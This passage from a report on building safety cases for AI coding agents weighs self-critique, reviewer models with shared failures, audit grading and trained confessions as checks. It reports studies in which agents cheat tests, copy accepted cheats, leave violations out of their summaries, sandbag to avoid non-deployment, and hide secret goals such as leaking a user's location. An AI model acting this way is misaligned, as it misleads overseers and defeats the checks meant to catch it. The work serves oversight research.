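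Supporters of self-critique can also point out that models often find a flaw as soon as somebody asks. In Transformer's example, Claude Opus 4.5 named glaring problems when users asked about them, which suggests that a direct question can bring out knowledge the model had not used. Tsui's result with the word "Wait" supports this. Models can also be good at reviewing code for bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the five most important findings in each of Claude Opus 5's reviews covered 71.9% of known bugs in proposed code changes. That would be a risk reduction factor of about 3.6 if somebody fixed every bug it found, but we can't assume that a model would catch its own bugs at the same rate.

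But the Opus 4.5 users had already seen the problem when they asked the model about it. Nobody collects examples of flaws that both the user and the model overlooked. A company that asks the model about every patch also has to deal with its answers about sound patches. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions to reconsider their answers, and all five lowered average accuracy. The more forceful instructions to switch answers increased harmful changes more than helpful ones.

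### What would justify separate credit

To measure self-critique, the company should save each draft before the agent reviews it and compare it with the final version. Somebody other than the agent has to find the flaws in both, using tests the agent did not write or experts who know the access rules. For each failure mode:

risk reduction factor = flaw rate in drafts ÷ flaw rate in final versions

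Any flaws the review introduces remain in the final versions, which can limit how much it reduces the flaw rate even if it repairs every original flaw. If 2% of drafts contain a permission flaw, a review that fixes all of them still reduces the rate by less than a factor of ten if it breaks more than about one in 490 sound patches. The company could avoid this by having the agent raise objections instead of editing the patch.

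The test should match the conditions in which the review will be used, and that takes a lot of work. To show that the review misses no more than one flaw in ten, the company would need it to catch 44 flaws in a row. If 2% of drafts are flawed, the company would have to examine about 2,200 drafts to find that many.

The company can then multiply the flaw rate in drafts by the effect of the review, or it can measure the flaw rate in finished patches without estimating the review's effect. Both methods give the same number of flawed patches. Knowing the review's separate effect is still useful, because the company can use it to estimate how many more flaws to expect if the review stops running, and to judge whether the review is worthwhile.

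## Whether a copy or a different model counts as a separate check

Instead of having the agent recheck its own patch, the billing company can send the patch to a new session of the same model, a version with different training, or another company's model. Each of these reviewers shares less with the agent than the one before, but any of them can still miss the flaw that the agent missed.

### What the reviewer and the agent have in common

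Ghanem, who proposed the coincident-failure ratio, also lists six things that a producer and a checker may share:

- Data: both learned from overlapping text and code.
- Lineage: both descend from the same base model or learned from the same teacher model.
- Training: the same vendor rewarded both for similar behaviour and tested them in the same way.
- Context: both work with the same instructions, documents and tools.
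- Method: both judge by learned patterns instead of fixed rules or mathematical proof.
- Standard: both check the work against the same thing, such as a written specification that may itself be wrong.

| Reviewer | What can still make it fail together with the agent |
|---|---|
| The same session | All six, plus everything the agent has written so far |
| A fresh session of the same model | Data, lineage, training and method, plus any context and standard the company leaves unchanged |
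| Another fine-tune of the same base model | Data, base weights and method, often part of the training, plus any unchanged context and standard |
| Another model family from the same vendor | The vendor's data and training habits, and method, plus any unchanged context and standard |
| Another vendor's model | Overlapping public data, sometimes a common base or teacher, and method, plus any unchanged context and standard |
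| Ordinary software that consults no model | The specification, and any faulty records that both rely on |

Switching to another vendor's model removes the shared training and some of the shared lineage. But vendors train their models on much of the same public code. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, in which the models made broadly the same errors. At least 62% of the programs had vulnerabilities.

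Ordinary software has none of the agent's learned habits, but its coverage is limited. A program that detects memory errors, for example, can't determine who should be allowed to open an invoice.

### How often models share mistakes

Two accurate models will usually agree simply because both are usually right. To find out how much their mistakes overlap, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured agreement beyond what chance would produce:

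similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often the two models would agree if they were independent but had the same accuracies. Independent models therefore score zero, and a higher score means that the two models' mistakes are more alike.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, similarity rose with accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and the study did not establish its cause. If the trend continues, a company that upgrades both its agent and its reviewer could find that the two make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common.

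Nine models in the study also judged other models' answers. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for the accuracy of the model being judged. A reviewer from another vendor may therefore be lenient towards an agent that makes similar mistakes.

More recent models show a similar pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested six frontier models: three Gemini models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model chose the better of two responses, and the study calculated the correlation between the models' errors. A correlation of zero means that the errors are unrelated, and one means that the models always err on the same items.

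Frontier judges from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 among the Gemini models. Between a frontier judge and a small open model, the correlation was only 0.07. In this test, the judges' errors were much less correlated when the judges differed in ability than when they differed only in provider.

There is less evidence about different fine-tunes of one base model. Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of a Qwen model that differed only in the random seed. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for pairs of different models in the same comparison. Fine-tunes with different purposes might have less correlated errors than these copies did.

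A common way to express the cost of correlation is to ask how many independent judges would provide as much information:

effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

Hossain and colleagues built a panel of ten judges from five small open models, each with two styles of prompt. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

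### Coding agents repeat an old experiment

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeats Knight and Leveson's test of 27 student programs, this time with programs written by AI. Five agent systems running 23 models received the original missile-defence specification and wrote programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the original entry test of 200 cases and were then run on a million more.

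Twenty-seven of the programs never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

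Faulty programs from different agent systems often failed on exactly the same inputs, as happened in 87 of 158 pairs.

Redundancy still reduced failures, from an average of 387 in a million for a single program to 131 when three programs voted. However, one program caused more than half of the individual failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting that program.

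In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then had groups of the remaining programs vote. On average, a single program solved 88% of problems completely, groups of three solved 90% and groups of five solved 91%.

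Groups of three from a single model achieved 27% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and groups that mixed models achieved 44%. Mixing programming languages helped less, and mixing prompt styles or asking for unconventional solutions hardly helped.

Programs that fail in different ways could also share a cause. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 patterns, but most of them relied on the same bad shortcut. A company that compares only which tests two programs fail could overestimate how different their faults are.

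In this study, the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models, which seems to contradict Goel's trend. The results probably differ because Goel and colleagues compared models of similar ability, while many comparisons here paired a strong model with a weak one. Weak models often shared simple mistakes that strong models avoided. The low correlation between frontier and small open judges fits this explanation.

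Neither coding experiment measured how well one model reviews another's code, and Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest frontier models.

### Predicting which models will fail together

A company may want to shortlist reviewers before it has collected enough flaws to test them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) proposes doing this with ordinary chat replies. Tieman and Markou collected the replies of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed pairs of replies together, as in a zip file. Pairs with many patterns in common take up less space.

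Tieman and Markou measured how differently two models write, adjusting for the length of the replies and the characters in them. On all ten benchmarks, pairs that wrote more differently chose the same wrong answer less often, even after controlling for ability and differences in meaning. The link was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12). Differences in meaning predicted no further reduction in shared errors.

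Groups of five models chosen by this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers under majority vote than other groups of similar ability, a risk reduction factor of about 1.1. The method could help a company decide which reviewers to test first, but the company would still need to test them. Tieman and Markou did not try the method on agents that use tools.

### What agreement cannot reveal

Suppose two reviewers approve every patch in a month. They may both be right, or they may both have missed the same flaws. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied this problem with pairs of models that judged whether claims were true. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

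chance that both accept a false claim = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The second term is the covariance between the model's errors and the reviewer's. A company can reduce the total by choosing a reviewer that makes fewer errors or one whose errors are less correlated with the model's.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on five datasets. They read the models' verdicts from their outputs and also with probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% within families. With another type of probe, that share was slightly higher across families.

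Suppose two reviewers each approve 10% of flawed patches. By the formula, they both approve 4.2% of flawed patches if their errors have a correlation of 0.36, and 1% if their errors are independent. Replacing one with an equally accurate reviewer from another family, at a correlation of 0.26, reduces the 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the related reviewer and halving its miss rate reduces it to 2.9%.

To use the formula, the company needs to know which patches have flaws. Without that knowledge, it can still catch some shared errors by asking questions with opposite answers. For example, it could ask both reviewers whether the patch lets a client's sales staff open an invoice, and then whether it stops them. A reviewer that answers yes to both questions must be wrong about one of them. If both reviewers answer yes to both, they share an error, and the company can tell this without knowing which answer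 is right.

But if both reviewers consistently misread the patch, their verdicts contain no contradiction. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no analysis of the verdicts alone can distinguish this case from correct agreement without some assumption about which claims are true. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both members of a typical pair accepted were false, but contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% false.

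A month of unanimous approvals therefore can't justify credit for the second reviewer.

### Agents that pick up one another's mistakes

Two models that make unrelated mistakes when tested may still begin to fail together in use. Vaid (2026) studied how this happens with reward hacking, which means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it, in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected the wrong answer. They were instructed not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete.

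The agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. In the main experiments, every agent ran GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 4% of agents cheated when the record contained only honest work, but 94% did when it showed a cheat that the automatic check had accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

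The agents' weights stayed the same throughout, so the increase came from the shared context. A company that tested each agent alone would not have seen it. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. Most of this effect disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, where the figures were 39% and 32%.

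The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with one bad test, so the results don't show how often such cheating starts in real use.

In one of Vaid's experiments, a reviewer running the same model as the workers approved only one of 172 cheats. A copy can evidently be a strong check on a failure that is visible in the code and that the rules plainly forbid. A misread access rule isn't visible in that way. A safety case would also need to show that the reviewer doesn't reject honest work.

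Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 still cheated, even though the cheats they saw were nearly always marked as rejected. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The billing company could also keep the reviewer from seeing which earlier patches passed.

### Grading the independence of an audit

The reviewer's model is only one source of dependence. A manager who wants the patch released may ignore the reviewer's objection, and a reviewer may rely on logs that somebody has altered. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading these problems separately. It uses "substrate" to mean the technical components an AI system depends on, including its model, tools and hosting.

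| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the agent | What the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model version, prompts, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Some tools, filters or hosting, but a different model version | Logs that the operator or provider could rewrite |
| 2 | An outside firm paid by the company | At most a cloud service, with a different model family and vendor | Signed records that an outside witness can verify |
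| 3 | A body appointed and paid by a third party | No learned component, and a separate route to the data | Records produced in secure hardware that proves which code ran |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because a failure in any one area can invalidate the audit. If a vendor won't disclose where its model came from, the substrate grade can't exceed 1.

Suppose the billing company hires an outside firm to examine signed and witnessed records, and the firm's reviewer runs on the agent's own model and tools. The audit gets a 2 for control, 0 for substrate and 2 for evidence, so its overall grade is 0. If the company instead used an internal team that examined records from secure hardware with other vendors' models and ordinary software, the grades would be 1, 3 and 3, for an overall grade of 1.

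Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate how well each arrangement would work. They multiply the chance that the auditor catches a fault the agent missed by the chance that the auditor reports it, provided the evidence would reveal the fault. For the outside firm, this is 9.9% × 0.9, or about 9%. For the internal team, it is 85.9% × 0.6, or about 52%. Both figures are for the type of fault the audit is least likely to catch.

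The inputs are assumptions, and no one has measured these rates in real audits. If the ordinary software adds less than assumed, the internal team's figure falls to 31%. Still, the example shows how a company could pay for an outside auditor and get little more than the agent's own opinion.

The lowest grade can also mislead. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest a minimum grade of 2 in each of the three areas for high-risk systems. The internal team doesn't meet that standard, but in Ghanem and Al-Bander's model it outperforms an audit graded 2 in every area, which would catch and report 46% of the hardest faults. They therefore want auditors to publish all three grades, and they describe their thresholds as provisional.

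A high substrate grade doesn't determine how much credit to claim either. Ghanem and Al-Bander used the result for the nine-judge panel, whose members came from seven model families, and assumed that each judge misses 10% of faults. On that basis, up to 46% of a judge's misses could have a cause common to the whole panel. For diverse industrial electronics, the range is 0.5% to 5%. Even a reviewer with a grade of 2 may therefore be much less independent than a well-designed backup in a chemical plant.

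### When a stronger relative is the better reviewer

A company may have to choose between a strong reviewer that resembles the agent and a weaker one that doesn't. Several of these studies support choosing the strong one. In Nogueira's experiment, the best single model solved 98% of problems, while the best pairing of different models solved 97%. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find errors that two weaker probes shared, but a more accurate probe was better at finding them.

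Hossain and colleagues compared a panel of three frontier models from different providers with a mixed panel of eleven judges that included small open models. The frontier panel was equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, and the mixed panel to 3.8. But the frontier panel's majority was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel.

The result reversed on a set of safety questions, where the frontier models were only slightly more accurate than the small ones. The mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time and the frontier panel 68%. The two gaps amount to about seven and ten answers, so neither is conclusive, but they suggest that diversity is more valuable when the strong models are only slightly more accurate.

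A majority vote also differs from a review, in which one objection can stop a patch. A weak judge can spoil a vote by outvoting a better one, but in a review it mainly causes false alarms. The averages from Hossain's study allow a rough comparison. A frontier judge was wrong on about 11% of items and a small open judge on about 34%. Using their error correlations in Gorbett's formula gives the following estimates:

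| Second judge | Share of the first frontier judge's errors it would expose | Share of all items on which the two would disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model from another provider | 52% | 11% |
| Small open model | 57% | 35% |

The weaker judge would expose slightly more errors, but somebody would have to settle three times as many disagreements. If the company has people who can do that reliably, the weaker, less related judge may be worth using. If those people start to dismiss its objections because most are wrong, the advantage disappears.

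Neither judge comes close to a risk reduction factor of ten. Exposing 52% or 57% of errors gives a factor of 2.1 or 2.3, assuming somebody correctly settles every disagreement. These figures also come from choosing between chat responses, so they are weak evidence about misread access rules.

If two models raise false alarms at the same rate, one that is closely related to the agent and misses 5% of its permission flaws should count for more as a check on that failure mode than an unrelated one that misses 20%. Until the company has measured both, it has reason to doubt the related model, but no reason to trust the other just because it's unrelated.

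## Self-reports: whether a model's admissions can be relied on

The billing agent finished its work and reported that it had followed its instructions and never accessed the live customer database. A reviewer who sees only the patch can't confirm this, because a forbidden command may leave no trace in the code. The agent has the full record in its context, but if it had broken the rule, its report about that might not be reliable.

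### A second output with its own reward

Ordinary training can penalize a model for admitting that it took a shortcut. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that penalty by scoring the answer and the admission separately.

The model first answers the user, and training rewards the answer for the usual mix of correctness, style, helpfulness and safety. A new message then asks the model for a report on that answer. The model lists every stated or implied instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. Another model judges how complete and accurate the report is. The judge's score affects only the reward for the report, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it gained by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

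OpenAI calls these reports confessions and trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write them. The model practised them in 25% of its training, according to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. The judge had no record of whether the model had broken a rule. OpenAI theorizes that a true account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a consistent false one.

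One experiment tested what happens when the judge is easy to fool. The model had to write text in which each sentence had a set number of words, and OpenAI chose a weak judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that was supposed to have 12 words, whether or not it did. As training went on, the judge got worse at spotting answers that broke the rule. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate until the model admitted nearly every violation.

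*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, the trained model was more likely to name an instruction it had broken and less likely to say it was unsure.

The results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. The model had read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say it was trying to stay below the limit. A developer who read such a confession would learn about the errors but not the motive, which is the more worrying part.

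### What the 4.4% measures

OpenAI ran the trained model through 12 evaluations that tempted it to misbehave, for example by making up facts, ignoring instructions or cheating on an impossible coding task. Averaged over the evaluations, the rate of "false negatives" was 4.4%. OpenAI defines a false negative as a case in which the model breaks an instruction and then doesn't confess, so the figure combines two things:

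false-negative rate = chance of misbehaviour × chance of no confession after misbehaviour

OpenAI's false-negative rate depends on how often the model breaks a rule and how often it then fails to confess, and only the second of these is a miss rate. An agent that broke a rule in 4% of its tasks and never admitted it would have a false-negative rate of 4%, slightly better than OpenAI's, though its confessions would catch nothing. Quartz treated OpenAI's figure as a miss rate, reporting that the model fails to confess about 4.4% of the time "when it actually breaks the rules". A miss rate of 4.4% would mean a risk reduction factor of about 23.

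Particle.news' *OpenAI Tests 'Confession' Channel to Get AI Models to Admit Misbehavior* reports an average confession probability of 74.3%. If that average covers only cases in which the model misbehaved, the model fails to confess in 25.7% of them. Confessions would then reduce undisclosed misbehavior by a factor of about 3.9, well short of the factor of ten that a protection layer normally needs.

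Averages over several evaluations can also be misleading. Suppose a company runs two tests of 1,000 tasks each:

| Test | Tasks in which the agent broke a rule | Violations it did not confess | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| B | 40 | 20 | 50% |

The false-negative rate is 40 out of 2,000, or 2%, for a factor of 50. The average of the two miss rates is 27.5%, for a factor of 3.6. If the company pools all 440 violations, the miss rate is 9.1%, for a factor of 11. The company could claim any of these factors from the same results. A safety case should instead give a factor of 20 for the kind of failure in test A and a factor of two for the kind in test B.

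OpenAI's results also varied in this way. The model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour in 11 of the 12 evaluations, according to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, which implies that it confessed to less than half in the other.

These factors matter only if somebody acts on the confession in time. OpenAI stresses that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it. If the billing agent admits to weakening a test, the company can still hold back the patch, but if the agent admits to having emailed customers' invoices to a stranger, the harm has already happened.

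### Training models to reveal what they were told to hide

OpenAI's evaluations gave the model reasons to misbehave in its answers but few obvious reasons to lie in its confessions. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) tested a model instructed to keep a secret.

They trained GPT-4.1 on 385 factual questions, each of which appeared once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. After each answer, the user asked whether it was true, and the model learned to reply honestly. Li and colleagues then gave the model long tasks with a secret goal, such as sharing a user's location with an outsider while planning a day trip, and told it to keep the goal confidential. Afterwards, they asked whether it had a hidden objective. They scored the replies with F1, which combines two measures:

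F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score combines precision, the share of admissions that are true, with recall, the share of hidden goals that the model admits. The untrained model never admitted to having a hidden goal, so its F1 score was 0. The trained model scored 0.98 and made false admissions at most 1% of the time. Under further questioning, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

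Li and colleagues also investigated why the training worked. If the model learned to admit wrong answers but not to produce them, later questioning recovered no details of its secrets. On hard questions that the model consistently got wrong, training it to give the factually correct verdict on its answers removed most of the benefit, while training it to give the verdict it believed restored much of it. The method seems to teach a model to report what it believes, which helps against concealment but not against mistakes the model is unaware of.

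The trained model pursued its secret goals as successfully as before. It also became less obedient to the developer, following the developer's instruction over a user's conflicting one 61% of the time, down from 72%. Admitting the secret meant disobeying the developer, so part of the improvement may come from weaker obedience rather than greater honesty. Li and colleagues add that a goal acquired in training might be harder to extract than one the model read in its instructions.

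In *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, Anthropic researchers compared several methods in five settings where models made statements they believed to be false. According to a summary of the paper, general honesty training raised the share of honest responses from 27% to 65%. Simple methods worked best, so a special channel for confessions may not be essential.

A model may confess more often without becoming more honest. If it never meant to hide anything, it may have learned to check its work more thoroughly and describe problems more precisely. This lowers the miss rate just as well, but it is little evidence of how the model would behave if it had something to hide. Experiments on models trained to lie have a related problem. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) shows that these models often don't believe the opposite of what they say, which makes both good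 and bad results from lie detectors hard to interpret.

### When a failure also spoils the report

The main argument against crediting self-reports is that they are circular:

1. The agent that may have failed is also the agent that writes the report.
2. The report reveals a failure only if the agent recognises the failure and is willing to disclose it.
3. Some failures prevent the agent from recognising them, and others give it a reason to conceal them.
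4. After such a failure, the agent reports that all is well, exactly as it would if nothing had gone wrong.
5. A clean report is therefore no evidence against those failures.

A developer who wants a model's self-report to count as evidence must show that the failure doesn't impair the model's ability to recognize it or the model's honesty about it, and the report itself can't show this. The third premise is true of only some failures, so the argument has to be applied to each failure mode separately.

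Suppose the billing agent has misread the access rule. If the company asks whether the patch follows the rule, the agent will sincerely answer yes, so making it more honest would not help. Its answer is therefore not evidence that it read the rule correctly.

Suppose the agent could not get an old test to pass, so it added a line that returns the expected answer for that test alone. The agent knows what it did, so a direct question may be enough to reveal the shortcut unless the agent has a reason to hide it. Barak and colleagues expect such deliberate misbehaviour to be the easiest for a model to confess, since it can point to the offending line. A measured confession rate for these shortcuts could justify some credit.

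The agent might also overlook a violation. For example, it might run a maintenance script that writes to the live database, but miss this in the script's output because it is looking for something else. Since it knows the rule and has the evidence in its context, a question about the database could prompt it to look again, much as self-critique can reveal a leftover debugging line. The company could measure how often this works by planting similar oversights.

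If the agent is deliberately deceiving the company, however, a false report is part of the deception. Confession rates for ordinary shortcuts are almost no help in predicting whether such an agent would confess.

OpenAI found that nearly all the missed confessions in its tests came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This is mildly reassuring about deception, at least in that model. But it means confessions failed mainly on honest mistakes, which for the billing company include the misread access rule.

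### Whether honesty is the easiest policy

Barak and colleagues reply to the worry about deception by arguing that honesty may be the easiest way for a model to earn its reward. Suppose a coding task is so hard that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training will favour the trick. A lie in the confession might also fool the judge half the time, but an honest admission is easy to write and verify. If the judge accepts honest admissions more than half the time, training will favour honest confessions. The word-count experiment fits this prediction.

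Word counts are unusually easy to verify, though. Suppose an agent has tampered with its test results so subtly that the judge would notice only 1% of the time if the agent didn't mention it. If the agent does explain the tampering, the explanation is so complicated that the judge wrongly marks it as inaccurate 5% of the time. The agent then gets full marks 99% of the time by staying silent and 95% of the time by confessing, so training favours silence. The developer could give the judge more time, or plant shortcuts that the judge knows about in advance, but would then have to hope that the agent also confesses to shortcuts nobody planted.

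The separation of rewards is also easy to undermine. ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions may stop working if developers use them to train away bad behaviour, because this favours models that hide their misbehaviour as well as models that behave well. The billing company could create the same pressure without any training by trying several agents and keeping the one with the fewest confessions, which may be either the best-behaved or the most secretive.

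The model may have an advantage over an outside reviewer, because while it writes the confession it can draw on its internal activations from the original task. Barak and colleagues had not yet tested how much this helps, but an experiment by Li and colleagues gives a hint. When the trained model answered questions about work that the untrained GPT-4.1 had done, it detected hidden goals slightly less well, recovered fewer details, and was easier to mislead with an innocent cover story.

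*Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the developer trains an honest persona in a small set of extra weights. These weights stay off while the model works and switch on only for the report, so training the persona can't change how the model does its main job. The persona still relies on the model's ordinary weights, so it could easily share the agent's misreading of an access rule.

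Barak and colleagues note that a confession may also leave out a problem the developer didn't ask about, even if the model answers every question honestly. The model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, is less structured and may reveal such problems. In their early comparison, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the chain of thought, although the tests measured things like the influence of a hint and were not designed around wrongdoing.

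### What agents leave out of ordinary reports

Most coding agents have no special training in confession and finish with an ordinary summary of their work. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) examined what agents put in these summaries after cheating. Seven models each attempted 20 small programming tasks under six conditions. In every task, one of the five tests contradicted the written specification, so an agent could pass all five only by breaking the specification or changing the test.

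Two Claude models never cheated. The other five cheated in 467 of their 600 attempts, and in 97% of those cases the agent's reasoning showed it had recognised the conflict. Two AI judges assessed whether each summary clearly explained the conflict to the user. The last column below treats the summary as a safeguard, assuming somebody acts on every clear explanation.

| Model | Attempts with cheating, out of 120 | Explained clearly | Risk reduction factor |
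|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 | 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 | 6.4 |

The agents disclosed 55% of the cheating if partial explanations are counted, for an overall factor of 2.2. Some partial explanations, such as a reference to a "compatibility value", were so bland that a busy reader could miss them.

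The agents nearly always knew about the conflict, so honest mistakes can't explain most of this silence. But often they didn't lie either. An agent that rewrites its solution to satisfy a bad test can truthfully report that all tests pass. Anthropic points out that lie detectors assess only what a model asserts, so they can't find what it leaves out. The silence also doesn't have to come from a settled plan to deceive. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* argues that models oversell their work and declare it finished too early without having a consistent tendency to deceive.

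Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026), in *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, ran the same kind of task on 44 versions of models released between March 2025 and October 2026. They estimate that agents mentioned the conflict in about 83% of attempts where they did not cheat, but only about 51% where they did. A developer who measured disclosure on honest work would find a miss rate of 17% and a factor of nearly six. The reports were less informative when the agent had cheated, which is when the developer needed them, with a miss rate of 49% and a factor of about two.

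These estimates are rough because a simple keyword search missed many disclosures, and the correction relies on 30 hand-checked reports in each group. Allowing for that uncertainty, the factor after cheating is between about 1.6 and 2.9. It may also be too high, since an agent can mention that a test is faulty without admitting that it wrote code to get around it.

Some newer models did much better. Claude Opus 5 cheated once in 60 attempts and disclosed the conflict every time, and GPT-6.1 Sol never cheated and disclosed the conflict in 87% of its reports. But a newer version of a model sometimes disclosed less. By the keyword search, Kimi K3 disclosed the conflict in 67% of its reports and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in 17%, though both cheated in at least 90% of attempts. Ozer and colleagues caution that newer models may recognise the test and behave better than they would in real use.

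A clearer instruction helped more than any report. Ozer and Nti told all seven models that the specification took priority over a contradictory test, and that they should leave such a test failing and explain why. None of them cheated in 280 attempts. The billing company should include an instruction like this, but it is not a protection layer, and neither is better training.

### Why an admission counts for more than a denial

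When the billing agent admits to a violation, it usually gives the company something to check, such as a command or a line of code, while a denial leaves the company with nothing to look up. Agents also have more reason to falsely deny a violation than to falsely admit one, at least if their training rewarded them for appearing successful.

The difference can be put in numbers. Let f be the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule, m the chance that it doesn't admit a violation, and a the chance that it admits to one that never happened. Then:

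chance of a violation after an admission = f(1 − m) ÷ (f(1 − m) + (1 − f)a)

chance of a violation after a denial = fm ÷ (fm + (1 − f)(1 − a))

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2% of tasks, hides 25.7% of its violations and falsely admits a violation in 5% of the tasks where it broke no rule. An admission then raises the chance of a violation from 2% to about 23%, and a denial lowers it to about 0.55%. Both are useful, but the value of a denial depends on the agent's honesty. If the agent starts hiding every violation, a denial leaves the chance at about 2%, the same as with no report. Any violation it did admit would still deserve attention.

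The company can also measure the agent's rate of false admissions much more easily than its rate of false denials. It needs only a large number of tasks in which the agent committed no violations to measure false admissions. Measuring false denials requires violations that somebody else has discovered, and that sample is least likely to include the ones the agent hides best.

Models may deny misconduct almost automatically. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) described situations to models, asked how they would behave, and compared their answers with what they did. The correlation was only 0.04. On two of the tests, the models nearly always denied that they would behave badly, so their answers carried little information. Predicting behaviour is a different task from reporting on finished work. Ozer and Nti found a similar gap: GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas,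 then cheated in 86% of the coding attempts.

Admissions can be false too. *Did you lie?* tested for traits that the models had not been trained to show, such as inventing citations. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to four of them in 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. If the false-admission rate in the example above were 20%, only about 7% of admissions would be true. Even a detailed confession can be false. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a model with no implanted bad behaviour produced a specific and alarming confession.

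An admission is therefore a good reason to investigate, but not proof of misconduct. The billing company can have ordinary software hold back any patch whose report contains an admission until a person has reviewed the patch. If the agent confesses falsely, the company loses some of that person's time. The company should still run all its other checks on a patch whose report contains no admission.

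The company will also learn more from specific questions than from a general request for a summary. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) asked models whether they had made inaccurate statements or omitted key facts in their last response. The company could likewise ask whether the agent changed any tests, wrote code for one particular test input, or met an obstacle it had not mentioned.

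The company can answer some questions without relying on the agent's report. If the database keeps a log that the agent can't edit, a short program can search it for connections from the agent's account. The result is the same whether the agent is honest, mistaken or lying.

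## Checks the model writes but does not run

Somebody has to write the program that searches the database log, and the billing agent could do it in seconds. The company would then be relying on the agent again, but only to write the program. A person can read and test it before anyone depends on it, and ordinary software then runs it without the agent.

An author writes a check, a runner executes it and enforces the result, and a specifier decides what it has to test. The billing agent wrote its six tests and also specified them, since it took the expected results from its own reading of the access rule. The company's servers could run those tests perfectly and still approve the wrong rule. The agent could still have written the tests if someone who knew the client's contract had specified them and the company could confirm that they tested what that person had specified.

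The less the company can confirm about a check for itself, the more it has to trust the model that wrote it. A formal proof requires very little trust because software can confirm every step.

### A proof too long to read

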